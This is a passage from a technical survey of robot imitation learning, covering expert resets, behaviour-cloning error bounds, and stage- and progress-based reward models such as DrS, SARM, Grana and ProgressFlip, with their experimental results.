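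The tests of FILTER used simulated walking tasks and two versions of a large maze for a four-legged ant. Cloning matched the expert on the walking tasks without noise, so the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. Each method had 25 demonstrations of the walking tasks. FILTER found good policies significantly faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of the five environments, across ten runs.

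The best reset rate depended on the task. For walking, $\alpha = 0.5$ worked better than $\alpha = 1$, perhaps because the agent also had to learn to accelerate from a standstill before it could match the expert's stride. In the mazes, where exploration is harder, $\alpha = 1$ worked best.

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) report in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that FILTER's strongest maze results also relied on training with the expert's recorded actions, which the original paper did not mention. In their own tests on the large maze, FILTER scored zero without those actions, so expert resets alone were not enough to solve the task that had seemed to suit them best.

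The order of the starting states can also matter. In *Bidirectional Voronoi-Biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of resetting to demonstrated states when the reward is known. Backplay, which moves the starting point from the end of the demonstration towards the beginning, learned faster than uniform resets when a four-legged robot climbed a 0.4-metre box and when an arm moved a ring between pegs. Their own method uses no demonstrations, and its learning speed fell between the two. It grows a set of starting states outwards from the goal and a set of goals outwards from the ordinary start. It still has to reset the simulator to arbitrary states, so much of the benefit may come from the resets rather than the expert.

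### Does cloning's error grow with the square of the horizon?

The usual argument for cloning's $T^2$ error treats each step separately. A clone that chooses a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can increase the total error by as much as $T$.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic in some settings. They analysed clones trained with the log loss, which makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, and counted errors over whole episodes. With $n$ demonstrations from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode is of order $\log|\Pi|/n$. A departure costs at most $T$, so the gap is of order

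$$\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, a departure costs at most 1 and the horizon drops out of the bound.

This result assumes that the set of possible policies contains the expert's and that one set of parameters serves every step. If each step has its own policy, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the $T^2$ dependence returns. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that $T^2/n$ is the correct rate when the policy is a table of actions. A staged task may fall between these cases, since learning to grip a handle teaches a robot only a little about placing an object.

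For experts who sometimes vary their actions, the bound becomes $T\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, so the number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a fixed gap again grows with $T^2$.

These results are consistent with the lower bound for MMDP because Swamy and colleagues hold the training error at each step fixed as the horizon grows, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed.

A more serious objection is that Foster and colleagues' analysis requires a clone that takes exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is possible when the clone chooses between words or chess moves, but a robot's motor commands are continuous. If the expert commands a speed of 0.300 and the clone 0.301, an exact-match measure counts the clone's action as a complete failure.

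Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors of this kind can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart, and the behaviour that keeps one stable makes the other unstable. A learner that imitates the demonstrations closely will therefore destabilise one of the systems.

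The result covers any method that learns only from demonstrations, including IRL without practice, if the learned policy is smooth and any randomness in it doesn't depend on the state. If the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations avoids the problem in the worst case. But cloning can work well when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states.

In a simulation of their hard example, a policy trained by ordinary behavior cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. But doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settled on its own. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, committing to several actions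 at a time and collecting more varied data. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* instead divides continuous actions into a finite set and controls the resulting error.

Depending on the expert, the policy and the type of action, cloning error can grow with the square of the horizon, grow exponentially with it, or not depend on it at all. For a robot arm, the exponential result is a strong reason to include practice in the environment.

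### Training on expert transitions

Practice can't always start from a demonstrated state. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can place a real robot in the middle of a backflip, as a simulator can with a simulated one. Several methods therefore start every episode normally and use the demonstrations in other ways.

Ren and colleagues train the policy and its value estimates on a mixture of the agent's experience and the expert's. They argue that the agent doesn't need to find the best policy for each candidate reward. It only needs to do as well as the expert under those rewards, on average. If a candidate also places a reward on some unexplored leaf of the binary tree, the agent can ignore it. Over $K$ rounds, the average policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies

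$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_\pi(K)}{K}+\frac{T\,\mathrm{Reg}_f(K)}{K}.$$

$\mathrm{Reg}_\pi(K)$ is the total amount by which the agent falls short of the expert under the rewards chosen in each round. $\mathrm{Reg}_f(K)$ is the reward player's total shortfall, per step, compared with the best single reward in hindsight.

Their first algorithm, HyPE, applies this directly in the environment. The second, HyPER, also learns a model that predicts the result of each action and performs expert resets inside that model. In the large maze, these resets begin near the end of the demonstrations and move towards the start as training goes on.

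HyPE and HyPER both learned faster than FILTER on noisy walking tasks. In the large maze, HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning. HyPE with real expert resets and HyPER both overtook cloning, but HyPER needed only about a tenth as much interaction to reach cloning's level. Expert actions and expert starting states therefore seem to help in different ways, and this task needed both. HyPER's advantage depends on an accurate model, which may be hard to learn for contacts such as a gripper slipping on a handle.

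*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) uses expert transitions in two ways. One of them, *expert replay bootstrapping*, adds the transitions to the agent's stored experience and scores them with the current learned reward, so the agent can learn that placing the object is valuable before it has done so itself.

*Expert Q bootstrapping* helps with credit assignment. Normally, the value estimate for a state depends on what the current policy would do next. If the robot would drop the object outside the drawer, holding it over the drawer appears to have little value, even though the expert succeeds from there. The method replaces the next state's value with

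$$V(s') = \eta\log\!\Big(e^{Q(s',a_E)/\eta}+e^{Q(s',\tilde a)/\eta}\Big),$$

where $a_E$ is the expert's next action, $\tilde a$ is the policy's, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the formula favours the better one. If their estimated values are 10 and 4 and $\eta = 1$, the result is just over 10. High values can then spread back along the demonstration before the policy has learned the later actions. They may overstate what the robot can achieve at present, because they assume that it could act like the expert at the next step.

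These methods reached 70% of the expert's score 2.1 to 18 times faster than maximum entropy IRL on four simulated movement tasks. Wu and Choudhury also tried a tree with seven levels in which 20% of actions were random and the agent could climb back up after a mistake. Unlike cloning, the agent with expert replay could recover from wrong turns, because it also learned from its own experience. This tree had a reward at every correct step, so it was much easier to explore than one with a single rewarded leaf.

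### Staying close to what the expert did

Even with expert transitions, an agent may still try the other paths to find out that they are bad.

Wu and colleagues prevent this with *pessimism*, which means giving low value estimates to actions that the data don't cover. In the binary tree, every demonstrated action goes left, so a pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to going right and follows the expert without searching the rest of the tree. To make IRL pessimistic, they replace its reinforcement learning step with an offline algorithm, which is designed to learn from a fixed dataset. They still add the agent's new episodes to that dataset, so the agent can learn to recover from its mistakes.

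The experiments paired four offline algorithms with four movement tasks. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the agent reached a stable 90% of the expert's score in fewer rounds than with expert replay alone. Both exceptions were on Half-Cheetah. In a small maze, pessimistic IRL reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for expert replay with an ordinary algorithm. Searching less therefore made a large difference, even though pessimistic IRL and expert replay both had the expert's data.

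The method works less well if the agent can't do what the expert did. A robot with a shorter arm might need to approach the drawer from a different side, and pessimism would make it less likely to find that route. Wu and colleagues mention this limitation but don't test it.

### Goals just beyond the agent's ability

Cago, a January 2026 method, gives the agent a suitable goal for each episode and lets it get there by itself. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, describe the procedure:

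1. Pick a demonstration and start from its initial state.
2. Find the latest demonstrated state that the agent has visited often enough, for example 100 times.
3. Choose a goal at random from the states around it, within a distance of, say, 10% of the demonstration's length.
4. Let the agent try to reach the goal, then let a cloned policy take over and explore further.

If the agent often reaches step 80 of a 200-step demonstration, Cago picks its next goal from between steps 60 and 100. CSIRL also moves its subgoals as the agent improves, but it places them where value estimates disagree. Cago trains the agent inside a learned model of the environment, and its reward is minus the estimated number of steps to the goal rather than a reward inferred from the demonstrations.

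Duan and colleagues tested Cago on 11 robot manipulation tasks with 10 or 20 demonstrations each. It had the best final results on the five hardest Meta-World tasks and on three tasks for a simulated hand. On three tasks from ManiSkill, another robotics benchmark, it was the only method with a high success rate. MoDem, which starts from a cloned policy and repeatedly trains on the demonstrations, learned faster at first on the hand tasks, but Cago was ahead after a million steps.

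In tests on three of the tasks, performance fell significantly when the goal was always the end of the demonstration, or when the goal advanced with training time regardless of the agent's ability. This resembles the result for automatic discount scheduling, where setting the discount by measured progress worked better than setting it by a fixed timetable. Replacing the cloned explorer with random actions also slowed learning.

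Cago has some weaknesses, mostly in how it measures ability. The visit counts never fall, so an agent that forgets how to grasp keeps receiving later goals. Cago also looks for the latest familiar state without checking that the agent has reached the earlier ones. In camera images, a drawer that is closed at the end of the task may look the same as it did at the start, so Cago could treat the whole task as within reach. Cago still needs to recreate the initial state of each demonstration, though not the states in the middle.

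### Packing a phone in four stages

Zhou and colleagues tested rewards and resets separately in WoVR+, published in October 2026. A two-armed robot had to move the base of a box into position, put a phone in it, turn the lid, pass the lid to the other gripper, and close the box. The task took about 700 steps, or 70 seconds.

The robot started with a policy trained on demonstrations and then practised in a *world model*, a network that predicts what the cameras will see after each action. The researchers could start an imagined episode from any recorded state, so they didn't need to reset the real robot. People marked where each stage ended in the recordings, and the researchers used these labels to train a separate image classifier for each stage. Each classifier gave a reward of 1 when its stage was complete.

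They compared five kinds of practice and then tested each policy on the real robot in 20 attempts from the ordinary start. The table shows completions out of attempts at each stage.

| Practice | Position base | Place phone | Hand over lid | Close lid | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (demonstrations only) | 20/20 | 10/20 | 7/10 | 6/7 | 30% |
| Ordinary starts, reward at the end | 20/20 | 11/20 | 11/11 | 10/11 | 50% |
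| Ordinary starts, stage rewards | 20/20 | 18/20 | 16/18 | 11/16 | 55% |
| Resets to the last stage only | 18/20 | 13/18 | 10/13 | 10/10 | 50% |
| Stage resets, arrival-matched | 20/20 | 18/20 | 18/18 | 4/18 | 20% |
| Stage resets, uniform | 20/20 | 17/20 | 16/17 | 15/16 | 75% |

Stage rewards alone raised success only from 50% to 55%, a difference of one attempt, but they made the training signal much more informative. The learning algorithm compares eight imagined attempts from the same starting point and learns nothing if all eight get the same reward. With a reward only at the end, rewards differed in 51% of these groups, compared with about 94% with stage rewards. The robot became much better at placing the phone, but then failed more often at closing the lid.

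The last two rows use the same stage rewards, world model and pool of starting states, and differ only in how often practice starts at each stage. Arrival-matched resets start at each stage in proportion to how often ordinary episodes reach it, so the last stage gets the least practice. Uniform resets give each stage a quarter of the starts. Switching to uniform resets raised success from 20% to 75%, almost entirely because the robot became better at closing the lid.

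Good rewards don't make up for too little practice at a stage. Practising only the hardest or last stage isn't enough either. When the robot was reset only to the last stage, it closed the lid every time it reached that stage, but it did so in only half of the attempts.

The arrival-matched result is surprising because the robot did worse at closing the lid than before it had practised, even though the last stage was still part of its training. One possible reason is that all the stages share a single policy, so updates from the earlier stages may have made it worse at the last one. Another is that the robot learned to leave the lid in a position that made closing difficult. The reward for the third stage doesn't depend on what happens next, and the robot completed that stage in all 18 attempts. Starting this policy from recorded lid-closing states would help distinguish the two explanations.

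The comparison with ordinary starts is less clear, because resets also make the world model more accurate. Its errors build up over a long imagined episode, and objects can drift or disappear before the robot reaches the last stage. Resets avoid this by starting from real recorded images. Training was also faster, with each round taking 28 minutes with uniform resets and 121 minutes with ordinary starts, and the resets produced 1.58 times as many informative groups per hour.

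With 20 attempts per method, the 95% intervals are 53–89% for uniform resets and 34–74% for ordinary starts with stage rewards, so the advantage of uniform resets over ordinary starts could be due to chance. The difference between uniform and arrival-matched resets is much too large to explain by chance in the 20 attempts. But results could also vary between training runs, and Zhou and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

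The experiment doesn't test uniform resets with a reward only at the end of the whole task, which would show whether stage rewards are still necessary once the robot gets enough practice at every stage. The experiment also can't show how practice affects a learned reward, because the stage classifiers stayed fixed during training. In adversarial imitation learning, the discriminator would keep changing, and uniform resets would improve its accuracy on the last stage only if it also trained on the episodes that started from those resets.

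## Stage and progress reward models for robots

The stage classifiers in WoVR+ learned from labels that people added to recordings, without comparing the robot with the expert. Many recent reward models for robots are similar. A network learns to estimate the robot's current stage, or how much of the task it has completed, and this estimate serves as the reward.

A progress model is trained to reproduce labels, which may come from a simulator, a human annotator, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) or the timing of events in a recording. Strictly speaking, this is not IRL, which infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. If the robot finds a useless behaviour that earns a high reward, a fixed progress model will keep rewarding it, whereas IRL can correct the reward in its next update.

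### One discriminator per stage

Once a GAIL agent matches the expert, its discriminator can no longer guide a new robot. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) avoids this problem by training discriminators to separate successful attempts from failed ones, which remain different however good the robot becomes. A simulator checks which attempts succeeded. Demonstrations are optional because they only add successes to the training data. DrS therefore isn't IRL, even though its implementation resembles GAIL's.

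For a task with several stages, DrS also needs a simple test for each stage, such as whether both fingers of the gripper are touching the handle. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the highest stage that each attempt reaches.
2. For each stage $k$, train a discriminator $D_k$. Attempts that got past stage $k$ are the positive examples, and attempts that got no further are the negative ones.
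3. Give each new state $s'$ in stage $k$ the reward
$$R(s') = k + \alpha \tanh\big(D_k(s')\big).$$
4. Update the policy on these rewards.

The function $\tanh$ maps any score into the range from −1 to 1, so rewards in stage $k$ lie between $k - \alpha$ and $k + \alpha$. Rewards in the next stage start at $k + 1 - \alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the two ranges don't overlap, so every state in a later stage earns more than any state in an earlier one. Mu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/3.

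For example, suppose the drawer is shut in stage 0 and open in stage 1. A robot with a firm grip on the handle of the shut drawer has a score $D_0 = 1.5$ and receives a reward of $0 + 0.905/3 \approx 0.30$. Another robot has opened the drawer but left its arm in an awkward position, with $D_1 = -2$, and receives $1 - 0.964/3 \approx 0.68$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the first robot would receive 0.72 and the second 0.23, so the reward would be higher for holding the handle of a shut drawer than for opening it.

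This ordering holds for single steps but not for whole episodes. If the robot often knocks the drawer shut while trying to place the object, it may collect more reward by standing next to the open drawer. The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.8, which gives a reward ten steps away about a tenth of its weight, so the agents depended heavily on the guidance within each stage.

DrS learns rewards on one set of simulated objects, and these rewards are then used to train new agents from scratch on other objects. The pick-and-place reward was learned on 74 objects and tested on about 1,600. The reward for turning taps was learned on 10 and tested on 50, and the reward for opening cabinet doors was learned on only 4 and tested on 6. Nearly all of the more than 1,000 task variants are therefore pick-and-place. In all three task families, DrS did better than a reward equal to the stage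 number alone. On pick-and-place and taps, it did about as well as handwritten rewards. Writing the cabinet-door reward by hand took more than a month and over 100 lines of code, while the stage tests for DrS took seven lines.

Mu and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of their method on pick-and-place. One used GAIL's discriminator and added the stage number when training new agents. The other kept the success-and-failure discriminator but treated the task as a single stage. Both trained the original agent about as well as the full method did, but neither could train new agents on new objects. A reward can work for the agent trained alongside it but fail for later agents, because the original agent learns from each version of the reward in turn, while a new agent has only the final version.

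The exact division into stages mattered less. New agents still learned with two stages, though more slowly than with three. Relaxing the test for a correctly placed object from 2.5 to 10 centimetres made little difference.

DEMO3 (Escoriza, Hansen et al., 2025) combines stage rewards of this kind with demonstrations and a learned model of the environment. REDS (Kim, Heo et al., 2025) learns from videos already divided into subtasks. It identifies the current subtask by comparing the video with written descriptions, so it doesn't need a simulator to report the stage.

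### Elapsed time as a measure of progress

The easiest way to label progress in a video is by elapsed time, so that a frame halfway through gets 0.5. This works poorly when the length of a stage varies. Suppose one expert opens a drawer in 4 seconds, another needs 64 seconds because it sticks, and both take 16 seconds to do the rest. The open drawer gets a label of 0.2 in the first video and 0.8 in the second, although the same amount of work remains. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that labels for a fully flattened T-shirt also ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

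Their remedy is to have people mark where each subtask begins and ends, and then give each subtask a fixed share of the total progress. If $\bar\alpha_k$ is the average fraction of a demonstration that subtask $k$ takes up, a frame in that subtask gets the label

$$y_t = \sum_{j<k} \bar\alpha_j + \bar\alpha_k\, \tau_t,$$

where $\tau_t$ rises from 0 to 1 during the subtask. Opening the drawer takes up 20% of one video and 80% of the other, so its share is 50% and the open drawer gets 0.5 in both. In the T-shirt data, the steps up to and including flattening take up 35% of the time on average, so a flattened shirt always gets 0.35.

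SARM has two networks. One predicts the current stage from the first frame of the episode and eight more frames taken a second apart. The other uses that prediction to estimate progress within the stage. The training data includes short stretches of reversed video as examples of lost progress.

Within a stage, the label still depends on elapsed time, so a demonstrator who fumbles for ten seconds before gripping the handle appears to make steady progress throughout. The dataset excludes trajectories with serious mistakes, which keeps the labels cleaner but removes examples of real failures.

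SARM correctly classified 35 of 36 real folding attempts, which were divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. ReWiND classified 27 correctly. REDS also got 27 right according to the counts for each category, though its printed overall score implies about 21. On new demonstrations, SARM's mean squared error was 0.009, compared with 0.019 for ReWiND and 0.036 for REDS.

The SARM paper trains a policy by *weighted cloning*, which is behavioural cloning that gives some actions more weight than others, here according to how much the predicted progress rises over the next 25 actions. The robot doesn't practise, so this isn't reinforcement learning. With 200 hours of demonstrations of mixed quality, ordinary cloning folded a flattened shirt in 1 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in none. Weighting by SARM's predictions raised these counts to 10 and 8, while weighting by ReWiND's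 raised them to 6 and 3. Ordinary cloning on only the fastest 20 hours of demonstrations gave 7 and 0, so discarding slow demonstrations wasn't enough.

### Action types shared between tasks

SARM needs new stage labels for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) replaces these with 21 types of action, such as pulling or pouring, that recur in many tasks. These types cover more than 90% of 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks. One network recognises the type of action, and a second uses this to select which of its parts estimate progress.

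An action type is less specific than a stage, because recognising that the robot is picking up a plate doesn't show whether it is the first plate or the fifth. SARM2 also returns to a label based on time. For an episode of $T$ steps, its target is

$$-\frac{T-t}{T} = \frac{t}{T} - 1,$$

which is the elapsed fraction minus 1. In the drawer example, the open drawer again gets two different labels, −0.8 and −0.2. The researchers found this target easier to fine-tune on attempts of varying length, but it brings back the problem that SARM's labels were meant to solve.

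On ten tasks, SARM2 had a mean squared error of 0.020, 44% lower than ReWiND's 0.036. The abstract reports a reduction of 80% over the strongest baselines, but that figure is close to the improvement over general-purpose models that had no training on these tasks. Without action recognition, SARM2's error was 0.034, so action recognition accounts for most of the gain over ReWiND.

SARM2 also provided the reward for reinforcement learning on a real robot. The policies in the next table all started from the same checkpoint and trained with different rewards for three rounds on their own attempts. Robometer is a larger, general-purpose reward model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same tasks.

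| Reward | Fold flat shorts | Fold crumpled shorts | Clean whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Success or failure only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Fine-tuned Robometer | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

The drop from 4 to 2 with the success-only reward could easily be chance. But that reward clearly didn't help with crumpled shorts, where the robot must spend about three minutes flattening the fabric and gets no feedback until the end. SARM2's lead on the whiteboard is harder to attribute to chance. People labelled about 100 of the first policy's attempts before the rounds began, so SARM2 had already been trained on some of this robot's mistakes.

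### Finding the stages automatically

Two methods from 2026 identify the stages without human labels. Both learn from successful demonstrations, which makes them closer to IRL than SARM is, but neither infers a reward under which the expert is optimal.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, had a vision-language model divide 30 videos of each task into stages. Their method, STDR, trains one network to recognise the stage $k$ and another to estimate the progress $p$ within it. If there are $K$ stages, the reward is

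$$R = \frac{k}{K} + \frac{p}{K},$$

and it is 1 when the environment reports success. A robot halfway through the second of three stages earns $1/3 + 0.5/3 = 0.5$.

STDR is also designed to keep the robot from exploiting errors in the reward. If the recent images look too different from the training data, it resets the stage to zero. This avoids rewarding strange behaviour, but a robot that recovers from a slip in an unusual way could lose credit for stages it has completed. For tasks that involve grasping, a separate network must detect a stable grip before the stage can advance. In tests on two tasks without this check, the robot often moved towards the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

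On 14 simulated tasks, policies trained with STDR outperformed those trained with VIP and LIV, two rewards based on image similarity. STDR matched or beat handwritten rewards on several of the harder tasks, such as pushing an object with a stick. But on a cube-picking task in a different simulator, STDR reached only 63.2%, compared with 96.1% for the handwritten reward. With a real robot, Yang and colleagues only scored videos of successes and failures and did not train a policy.

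*GORDON* represents each frame as a graph of objects and the distances between them, leaving out the robot. Its reward increases as this graph gets closer to the final scene of the demonstrations. On long tasks, the reward rises in steps as the robot finishes each stage, so the method divides the demonstrations at those steps and trains a separate reward and policy for each part.

The researchers also tried handwritten rewards that used the simulator's exact state, with either one reward for the whole task or one per stage. The table shows success rates in percent.

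| Task | First stage, single handwritten reward | Whole task, single handwritten reward | Whole task, handwritten reward per stage | Whole task, GORDON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put item in drawer | 100.0 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 95.0 |
| Put shoes in box | 96.2 | 0.0 | 68.7 | 81.5 |
| Take shoes out of box | 92.0 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 56.2 |
| Empty container | 20.0 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 |

With a single reward, the robot usually learned the first stage in three of the tasks but never completed the second stage in any of them. People wrote this reward, and it used the exact state, so errors in a learned reward can't explain these failures.

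Dividing the task changes the reward, but it also gives each stage its own policy, and in GORDON the later policies start practising from states like those at the end of the previous stage. The rise from 0% to an average of 49.0% with handwritten rewards could therefore come from the new rewards or from the changes to the policies and their training. The further rise to 74.4% is better evidence for GORDON's rewards, because both methods divide the task and run the policies one after another. But those rewards depended on a bonus for states that a classifier recognised as the end of a stage. Without the bonus, the robot never completed the shoes-in-box task.

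### Reusing progress estimates on new tasks

A robot that has learned to insert a screw in one task shouldn't need a new reward model to judge screws in another. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, describe each subtask in ordinary language so that a single network can judge progress on all of them. The user supplies the subtasks in order. The network picks the one the robot is working on, estimates its progress $p$, and combines this with the number $k$ of subtasks before it:

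$$P = \frac{k + p}{K}.$$

In a nine-step model aeroplane assembly, a robot halfway through the seventh step has a score of $6.5/9 \approx 0.72$. If it drops a screw and has to restart that step, the score falls to $6/9 \approx 0.67$, because the first six steps are still complete.

The labels come from people who mark the end of each subtask and any periods when the robot performs poorly or loses progress. A fixed rule converts these marks into progress scores, which rise more slowly during poor execution and return to their value at the start of the subtask after a failure. Labeling this way took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for assigning scores directly.

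Grana was trained on 200 mostly short tasks. On 50 new tasks, with no further training, its root mean squared error was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for Robometer. When adapted to five longer tasks with 15 labelled demonstrations of each, it had the lowest error on all five. On the aeroplane task, it was off by 0.308 of a subtask, while SARM2 was off by 0.461 even with 100 demonstrations. Without the training on short tasks, Grana's network was off by 0.382.

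Grana's weak point is choosing the right subtask. On a ten-step model car task with no adaptation, it chose correctly 69% of the time and had an error of 1.38 subtasks. When GPT-6 chose the subtask and Grana still estimated the progress within it, accuracy rose to 87% and the error fell to 0.494.

Cao and colleagues also used the unadapted rewards to train policies on two new short tasks, through reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. The robot inserted a star in 13 of 20 trials and moved tubes in 8 of 12, compared with 10 and 5 for the best competing rewards. On the aeroplane and the car, weighted cloning succeeded in 7 of 12 trials each, compared with 5 of 12 for unweighted cloning. All four differences are in the same direction, but with so few trials each could be due to chance.

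### Failures that demonstrations never show

A reward model trained only on successful demonstrations has no real failures in its training data, so it can give a failing robot a high progress score. Training on reversed video helps a little, but a robot dropping a plate doesn't look like a reversed video of an expert picking one up.

Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressFlip*, get examples of failure from occasions when a person takes over a struggling robot. They treat the part of the stage before the takeover as failure and the part after it as recovery. Given two frames, their network estimates the relative progress $\Delta$, which is positive if the second frame is closer to completion. Pairs from demonstrations and recoveries have an exact target, the number of steps between them. For a failure, only the sign is known, because the robot may have stalled, taken a detour or undone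 its work. The training loss for those pairs is

$$\max(0,\; \Delta + m),$$

which is zero once $\Delta$ is below $-m$, for a small positive margin $m$. On a table-clearing task, replacing this with exact negative targets lowered the method's score for detecting failures from 91.8 to 60.1, where 50 is chance.

The labels are imprecise at the start of a stage. If the robot grips the handle well for five seconds and then slips, those five seconds are labeled as failure too. RoboLongR's correction is even less precise because it lowers the scores of the entire failed episode.

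The test set contained 183 episodes with takeovers and 317 without. On the real robot, every method trained on these tasks put frames in the right order almost perfectly, scoring at least 99.6 out of 100. Detecting failures was much harder. ProgressFlip did clearly better than the others with a score of 69.8, but it was still far from reliable. SARM scored 56.4, and STEAM, which uses reversed videos as negative examples, scored 55.4.

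For policy training, Gu and colleagues used weighted cloning and gave extra weight to difficult stages. They estimate the difficulty of stage $s$ as

$$\hat d_s = \frac{\text{failures in stage } s + 1}{\text{episodes that reached stage } s + 2}.$$

In the sticking-drawer example, 900 episodes reach the pulling stage and 630 fail there, so its difficulty is about 0.70, compared with 0.10 for gripping the handle. If each of the four stages supplies a quarter of the frames, a pulling frame gets a weight of about 3.3 and a gripping frame about 1.3, before adjusting for progress. This weighting makes better use of the data from a bottleneck but, unlike expert resets, doesn't give the robot more practice there.

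Across four simulated tasks and two real ones, the policies succeeded 70.8% of the time with ProgressFlip's scores and 59.2% with STEAM's. The real robot mixed a whiskey sour, a task with 17 stages, in 23 of 30 trials with ProgressFlip and 18 with STEAM. It cleared a table in 27 of 30 trials with ProgressFlip and 19 with STEAM. Keeping ProgressFlip's scores but switching to SARM's weighting method lowered the average success rate on the two real tasks from 83.3% to 56.7%.

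ProgressFlip had no advantage in a simulated pouring task, where both methods reached 52%. People had to take over before the robot spilled anything, so the recordings contained few clear failures to learn from.

### Withdrawing credit for undone work

Grana's formula assumes that completed subtasks stay complete. If the robot knocks the wing off the aeroplane while inserting a screw, the formula still gives it credit for attaching the wing. In *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed labels that can remove credit when a completed subtask is undone.

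One method divides each subtask into actions and gives each type of action a weight based on how long it usually takes. A successful action earns its full weight. A failed attempt that engages the object earns half, but only temporarily. An action that undoes earlier work removes the credit for that work. Progress is the remaining credit divided by the total for the completed subtask.

Suppose grasping an object has a weight of 2 and placing it in the drawer has a weight of 3. A grasp that slips initially earns a credit of 1, which raises progress to 1/5, and then loses it. A firm grasp raises progress to 2/5, and placing the object raises it to 1. If the robot later knocks the object out of the drawer and has to start again, it loses the credit for both steps and progress returns to 0.

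A vision-language model drafts the labels, people check some of the training data and all of the test data, and a program calculates the scores. The resulting model, NimCritic, was trained on 253,276 episodes, totaling more than 800 hours of robot and human video.

NimCritic's predictions don't fully follow the labelling rules. It scores each subtask separately and adds up the scores, and each earlier subtask keeps the score it had when it ended. Progress can fall within a subtask, but later damage to an earlier subtask doesn't lower that subtask's score. A separate output predicts from the whole video whether the task is complete, and could still detect the damage.

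NimCritic scored 0.86 for ordering frames by progress on LOOM, a set of 300 test episodes that the researchers labelled with the same rules. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 0.73. NimCritic also correctly judged whether the task was complete at the end 92% of the time. NimCritic's lead was largest on episodes with several subtasks, where it scored 0.95 and RynnValue, a specialised model, scored 0.17. But RynnValue reached 0.86 when the researchers gave it the same division into subtasks, so most of that gap came from the division.

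An older benchmark, VPB, is a more independent test because its labels don't come from NimCritic's rules. NimCritic scored 0.77 on it for ordering frames, compared with 0.73 for both general-purpose models, and judged completion correctly 82% of the time, compared with 67% for the best competitor. The credit rules were meant to handle episodes where the robot lost progress, but on those NimCritic scored 0.66 on familiar tasks and 0.67 on new ones, slightly below GPT-6-Sol's 0.71 and 0.69.

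In a third test, NimCritic recognized 96.7% of the successful attempts that people had selected from a large collection. This figure doesn't count failures that NimCritic marked as successes, so a model that marked every attempt as a success would score 100%.

### Accurate predictions and better policies

A progress model can predict well on recorded videos and still be a poor reward, so the two need separate tests.

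| Method | Source of the labels | Tested predictions | Trained policies with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrS | Simulator's stage and success tests | No | Reinforcement learning in simulation |
| SARM | People mark subtasks | Yes | Weighted cloning, plus a small reinforcement learning test |
| SARM2 | People mark actions and some attempts | Yes | Reinforcement learning on a real robot |
| STDR | Vision-language model and success signal | On a few real videos | Reinforcement learning in simulation |
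| GORDON | Demonstration timing and simulator's object positions | In part | Reinforcement learning in simulation |
| Grana | People mark subtasks and setbacks | Yes | Offline reinforcement learning and weighted cloning |
| ProgressFlip | Human takeovers and automatic stage division | Yes | Weighted cloning |
| NimCritic | Vision-language model, checked by people | Yes | Not in the main experiments |

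SARM, SARM2, Grana and ProgressFlip provide the best evidence on whether better predictions lead to better policies. In Grana's tests of four reward models on two tasks, lower prediction error always went with equal or higher policy success. SARM also had lower prediction error and higher policy success than ReWiND.

However, a reward model's frame-ordering score can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. In the ProgressFlip experiments on the real robot, four methods scored between 99.6 and 99.9 on frame ordering, yet the policies trained with them succeeded at making a whiskey sour in 23% to 77% of trials. Most frames in such a test show ordinary progress, which every model gets right, but a policy benefits more from correct scores in the few seconds when a grasp slips.

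Weighted cloning is also an easier test of a reward than reinforcement learning, because it only reweights actions already in the recordings. Reinforcement learning with new practice can lead the robot into states where the reward is wrong, and an error in a rarely visited stage may go unnoticed until the policy starts to exploit it.

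## Rewards learned from expert solutions for language models

The terms used for robots also apply to a language model working through a long problem. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word). In a conversation, a whole turn can count as one action. A worked solution is a demonstration, and an intermediate result that later steps need is a subgoal.

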